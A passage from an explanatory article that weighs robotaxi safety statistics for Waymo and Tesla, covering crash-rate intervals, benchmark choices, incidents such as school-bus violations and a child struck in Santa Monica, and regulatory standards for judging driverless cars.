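Waymo's own staff did this analysis, although they have published the methods in peer-reviewed journals. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison, *Rise of the machines*, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. They had to use Waymo's mileage, because nobody else records it, but they made their own judgments about the crashes.

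Their main difficulty was that companies had to report tiny scrapes that human drivers never mention to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. They counted doubtful cases as reportable. Of 372 crashes of driverless Waymos on public roads from 2021 to 2024, 64 counted as reportable.

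The cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles during that time, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles on the same kinds of road in the same urban areas, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The exact 95% Poisson interval for 64 crashes is 49.3 to 81.7, or 0.99 to 1.64 per million miles, which puts the reduction between 60% and 76%.

The interval assumes that the researchers sorted the crashes correctly, and the result depends heavily on that. If they had counted all 372, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, 83% higher than the human rate. But the two rates would be equal only if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 crashes they left out. The federal reports mention some police involvement in 16% of the excluded crashes across all companies. If the same share of Waymo's 308 should have counted, its rate would still be 44%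 lower than the human rate.

The results vary by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher according to the paper, or 4% higher according to the IIHS press release *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. The Austin figure is based on two Waymo crashes in 555,000 miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had 1.9. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% lower than the human rate.

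In San Francisco, Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark. The IIHS benchmark from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's is 6.71. Waymo's is higher partly because it corrects for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police, which raises it by a factor of about 1.5. It also gives more weight to the dense districts where Waymo's cars drive, while the IIHS benchmark covers a wide area that includes Oakland. Waymo's latest rate in the area, 0.67, is 90% below its own benchmark and 47% below the IIHS one, so anyone who quotes the 90% should say which drivers it refers to.

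Nearly half of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside, so part of the reduction in injuries came from having fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which an airbag went off fell by about as much as injury crashes.

Neither study shows how safe other companies' driverless cars are. Teoh and colleagues found 41 reportable crashes of driverless cars run by Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped driverless service in October 2023. They had no mileage data for Cruise, so they could not calculate its crash rate.

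### How many deaths to expect

At the 2013 US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about 2.4 deaths over 220 million miles and 3.0 over 271.3 million. Waymo has driven almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet with no deaths, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas, and says Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. The Dallas crash happened in August 2026, after the period that the 271.3 million miles cover.

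Leaving out the other two because of fault would be unfair, since the human figures also include drivers who did nothing wrong. A better benchmark is the number of drivers in fatal crashes, because a fatal collision between two cars involves two drivers. Teoh and colleagues' data include 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, we would expect about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. The chance of two or fewer is 6%, which is encouraging but just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

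Waymo also says it has too few miles for a reliable comparison of deaths. If its true rate of fatal crashes is half the human rate, it needs about 560 million miles for an 80% chance of showing an improvement. At 4 million miles a week, it would reach that distance in late 2027. Until then, the argument that its cars reduce deaths depends on the fall in serious injuries and on simulation. In Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

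### Nine Tesla crashes

Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin is hard to compare reliably with human drivers because the data cover few crashes and the mileage is uncertain. The service began in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, reports nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November, or one every 55,000 miles. Human drivers average one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, so Tesla's cars appear to crash nine times as often.

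Bad luck alone can't explain a gap that large. The Poisson interval for nine crashes is 4.1 to 17.1, or one crash every 29,000 to 122,000 miles. Different definitions of a crash might explain it, because Tesla's nine include a collision with an animal and one with a stationary object in a parking lot. Teoh and colleagues judged 22% of self-driving crash reports to be serious enough to report to the police. If that share applies here, Tesla had about two such crashes, compared with the 1.7 expected of human drivers in Austin over the same distance at the IIHS rate.

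Tesla's robotaxis had crashed 14 times by January 2026, with minor injuries in two of the crashes, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Texas Robotaxis Crash 4 Times More Often Than A Human Driver* divided an estimated 800,000 miles by 14 to get one crash every 57,000 miles, nearly the same rate as before. The article puts this at four times the human rate, rather than nine, because it used Tesla's own figure for minor collisions by human drivers. It adds that nobody can know how many crashes the monitors prevented.

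Tesla began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. In July, it claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Checking this claim requires knowing what "notable" means. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a blog critical of Tesla, counts 24 driverless crashes in the federal reports from May to September, including three each in May and June. It puts the distance at nearly 2 million miles, which gives about 12 crashes per million miles.

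Waymo has had fewer than six reported crashes per million miles this year, according to the Los Angeles Times. Waymo and Tesla report crashes under the same federal rules, so comparing Tesla with Waymo is fairer than comparing it with police records. Tesla's interval, 8 to 18 per million, is entirely above Waymo's figure. However, AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article written with AI, cites a Tesla report of 3.11 million driverless miles to mid-October. Over that distance, the same 24 crashes give about 8 per million, and the interval starts at 5, so the difference from Waymo is no longer clear.

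The injury comparison is even more sensitive to small changes, because its statistical significance depends on a single disputed crash. Human drivers in Austin would have had about 4.4 injury crashes in those 3.11 million miles. Tesla claims to have had none, and the chance of that at the human rate is 1.2%, which passes the usual test of significance. But Motorhead counts one driverless crash that put someone in hospital. The chance of one or none at the human rate is 6.5%, which doesn't pass.

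It is also unclear who was driving. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator had taken control, although Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, writes that every takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, but this is bound to be true because takeovers that end without a crash don't produce a crash report. Teoh and colleagues want the federal form to record whether the software, a person in the car or a remote operator was in control just before impact. They also want companies to report their mileage every month.

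### What a low crash rate leaves out

In every US state, drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. Austin's school district recorded about 20 cases in late 2025 in which Waymo cars drove past such a bus, some of them after the company had updated the software. That December, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars. No child was hurt, so none of these cases affected the crash rate, even though the same fault could have killed someone.

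Also in December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but many of them sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, and stalled cars blocked intersections until the company suspended its service. Koopman and Widen had named a power cut as a possible cause of shared failures the year before. A crash rate per mile doesn't count stalled cars, even if one blocks an ambulance.

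A crash can also go uncounted. In October 2025, a Waymo that was not ready for freeways mistakenly turned onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right lane. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports that a car trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Nothing touched the Waymo, and Waymo leaves out crashes in which its car made no contact, because police data do not list vehicles that cause a crash without being hit.

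Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. When the Waymo made a mistake, it was usually being too cautious. This fits the worry that a car that brakes or stops too readily is itself a danger. But the IIHS data suggest that Waymos get hit from behind no more often than human drivers do. Their rate was 40% lower, though the uncertainty interval just includes no difference.

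On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* reports that a crossing guard and other children were nearby. The car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and the child had minor injuries. In the crash statistics, this is one minor injury. Waymo argued that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed.

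That argument concerns how fast the car reacted, while NHTSA is also examining whether it was cautious enough for a school area. The same braking over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount, here 17² − 6² = 253, so it would have stopped a car that started at √253, or about 16 miles per hour. If the Waymo had been just over one mile per hour slower, it might not have touched the child. We can't tell from a crash rate whether a careful driver would have slowed down beside that SUV.

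### Which driver to compare with

The average crash rate includes people who drive drunk, text at the wheel or race. Teoh and colleagues consider it a useful benchmark because it reflects how people really drive, but they warn that a lower crash rate does not make a driverless car "safe". If impaired and reckless drivers covered 10% of the miles and had half of the crashes, everyone else would crash at 0.5/0.9, or about 56%, of the average rate. A driverless car that crashed 30% less than average would still crash more than these sober, attentive drivers.

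Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would pass even this stricter test. But nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so there is no reliable crash rate for careful drivers. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that at least compares its cars with newer human-driven ones, from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries. The company also compares its software in individual situations with a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger.

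Britain has written a stricter standard into law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must set safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer overall. The words "careful and competent" echo the British offense of careless driving, which means driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver. A court can convict a careless driver who has hit nobody. If regulators read the Act this way, a car that passes a stopped school bus falls below the standard, no matter how rarely its fleet crashes.

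### Unreasonable risk and safety cases

Engineering standards often define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Under this definition, some risk can remain if the developer could not reasonably have been expected to remove it. A car that can't avoid a falling tree may meet the standard, but one that gets stuck at a dead traffic light is harder to excuse, because power cuts are foreseeable. Waymo uses this standard to decide whether new software is ready, and says its crash statistics are not meant to show that the cars are safe enough. The standard's weakness is that the developer mostly decides what is reasonable.

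A safety case makes that decision easier to check. It is a written argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. UL 4600, a voluntary US safety-case standard that Koopman helped write, first appeared in 2020. It lists hazards and possible gaps that the argument has to address and requires developers to keep checking their claims after launch, but it sets no maximum crash rate.

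For school buses, a developer might claim that its cars always stop when the red lights flash. The evidence could include tests of how well the cameras detect the lights in rain and sun, and simulated encounters with buses on both sides of the road. The developer would also count the stopped buses its cars pass in service. The first few violations in Austin would have shown that the claim was false, long before the developer could have learned this from a crash rate. But a safety case can be badly argued, and its value depends on reviewers who are free to reject it.

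UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires systems to be free of unreasonable risk and not to cause reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. One of its tests for what is preventable uses a model of a competent and careful driver. When another car cuts in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. If the other car is 20 kilometers per hour slower, the gap shrinks by 6.4 meters in that time, so a collision after a cut-in at five meters counts as unavoidable.

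The United States has no federal driving test for software. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal equipment standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls afterward. This certification concerns the vehicle more than how well it drives. The Los Angeles Times reports that federal regulators gave Amazon's Zoox an exemption for its purpose-built robotaxis and are investigating whether Tesla certified the Cybercab properly. States decide who may run a driverless service, and in California a state commission controls its expansion into new cities. San Diego's council has asked the state to give cities a say.

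### The case against counting alone

Koopman's minimum standards for crash rates and for groups of victims still involve counting. He and Widen also argue that a good average should not excuse a negligent act. A person who runs a red light can't defend it by pointing to twenty years without a crash, and Koopman and Widen see no reason to treat a company's software more leniently.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, takes nearly the opposite view. In a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, he says the technology should be judged on data from millions of miles, not on a viral video or an isolated incident. He is right about rates, since one child's injury in Santa Monica hardly changes an estimate from 271 million miles.

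Koopman has the better argument about defects. A software fault can affect every car in the fleet, while one person's habit of passing school buses affects one car. Engineers can often reproduce the fault from a single recording, and they don't need an accurate crash rate before they fix it.

It is harder to say whether the cars should keep driving in the meantime. Waymo estimates that its fleet prevents about 13 injury crashes a week and one serious crash every eight days. If these estimates are right, grounding every car for a six-week repair would lead to about 78 more injury crashes, five of them serious. Keeping the cars in Austin off the roads only when school buses are running would prevent most of the danger and lead to only a tiny fraction of those extra crashes. A rule that grounds a whole fleet for any fault could therefore do more harm than the fault, but a good average doesn't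 justify refusing a restriction that does little harm.

### The cost of waiting

In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modeled many possible futures to compare introducing driverless cars when they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Introducing them early saved more lives in most of these futures, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

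Suppose driverless cars could take over a tenth of all driving in a country with 40,000 road deaths a year. Cars that are 10% safer than people would save 400 lives a year, and cars that are 90% safer would save 3,600. If the 90% safer cars are ten years away, using the 10% safer cars until then would save 4,000 lives. If experience on the road makes the better cars available two years sooner, that would save another 6,400.

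By the same numbers, cars that seemed 10% safer but were really 10% more dangerous would cause 4,000 extra deaths in ten years. If public anger then kept the better cars off the road for two years, another 7,200 people would die. Such a reaction is plausible. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down driverless programs. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and later a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

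Kalra and Groves's model also assumes that the cars' level of safety is known, but a regulator has to find it out. Kalra and Paddock calculate that cars would have to drive 11 billion miles to show that they cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers. Proving a 10% improvement would take even more miles, and no company could do it before launch. A rule that allowed driverless cars once they were 10% safer would therefore rely in practice on the developer's judgment.

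Expanding a fleet gradually limits the harm it can do while evidence is collected. By the end of 2023, Waymo's driverless cars had covered 10 million miles and had 17 crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged reportable. This showed, with 95% confidence, that their crash rate was below 2.6 per million miles, compared with about 4 for human drivers. If the cars had crashed twice as often as human drivers, they would have had about 40 more crashes than human drivers over those miles, most of them minor. Regulators could let a fleet grow in steps, based first on evidence about crashes of any kind, then about serious injuries and finally about deaths.

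Miles driven with old software may not show how safe a new version is. The new version would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it has serious crashes less often than human drivers do. At its present size, Waymo's fleet covers that distance in less than four weeks, but passengers and everyone else on the road would be exposed to the new version during that time. The company therefore still needs good reason to believe the software is safe before releasing it.
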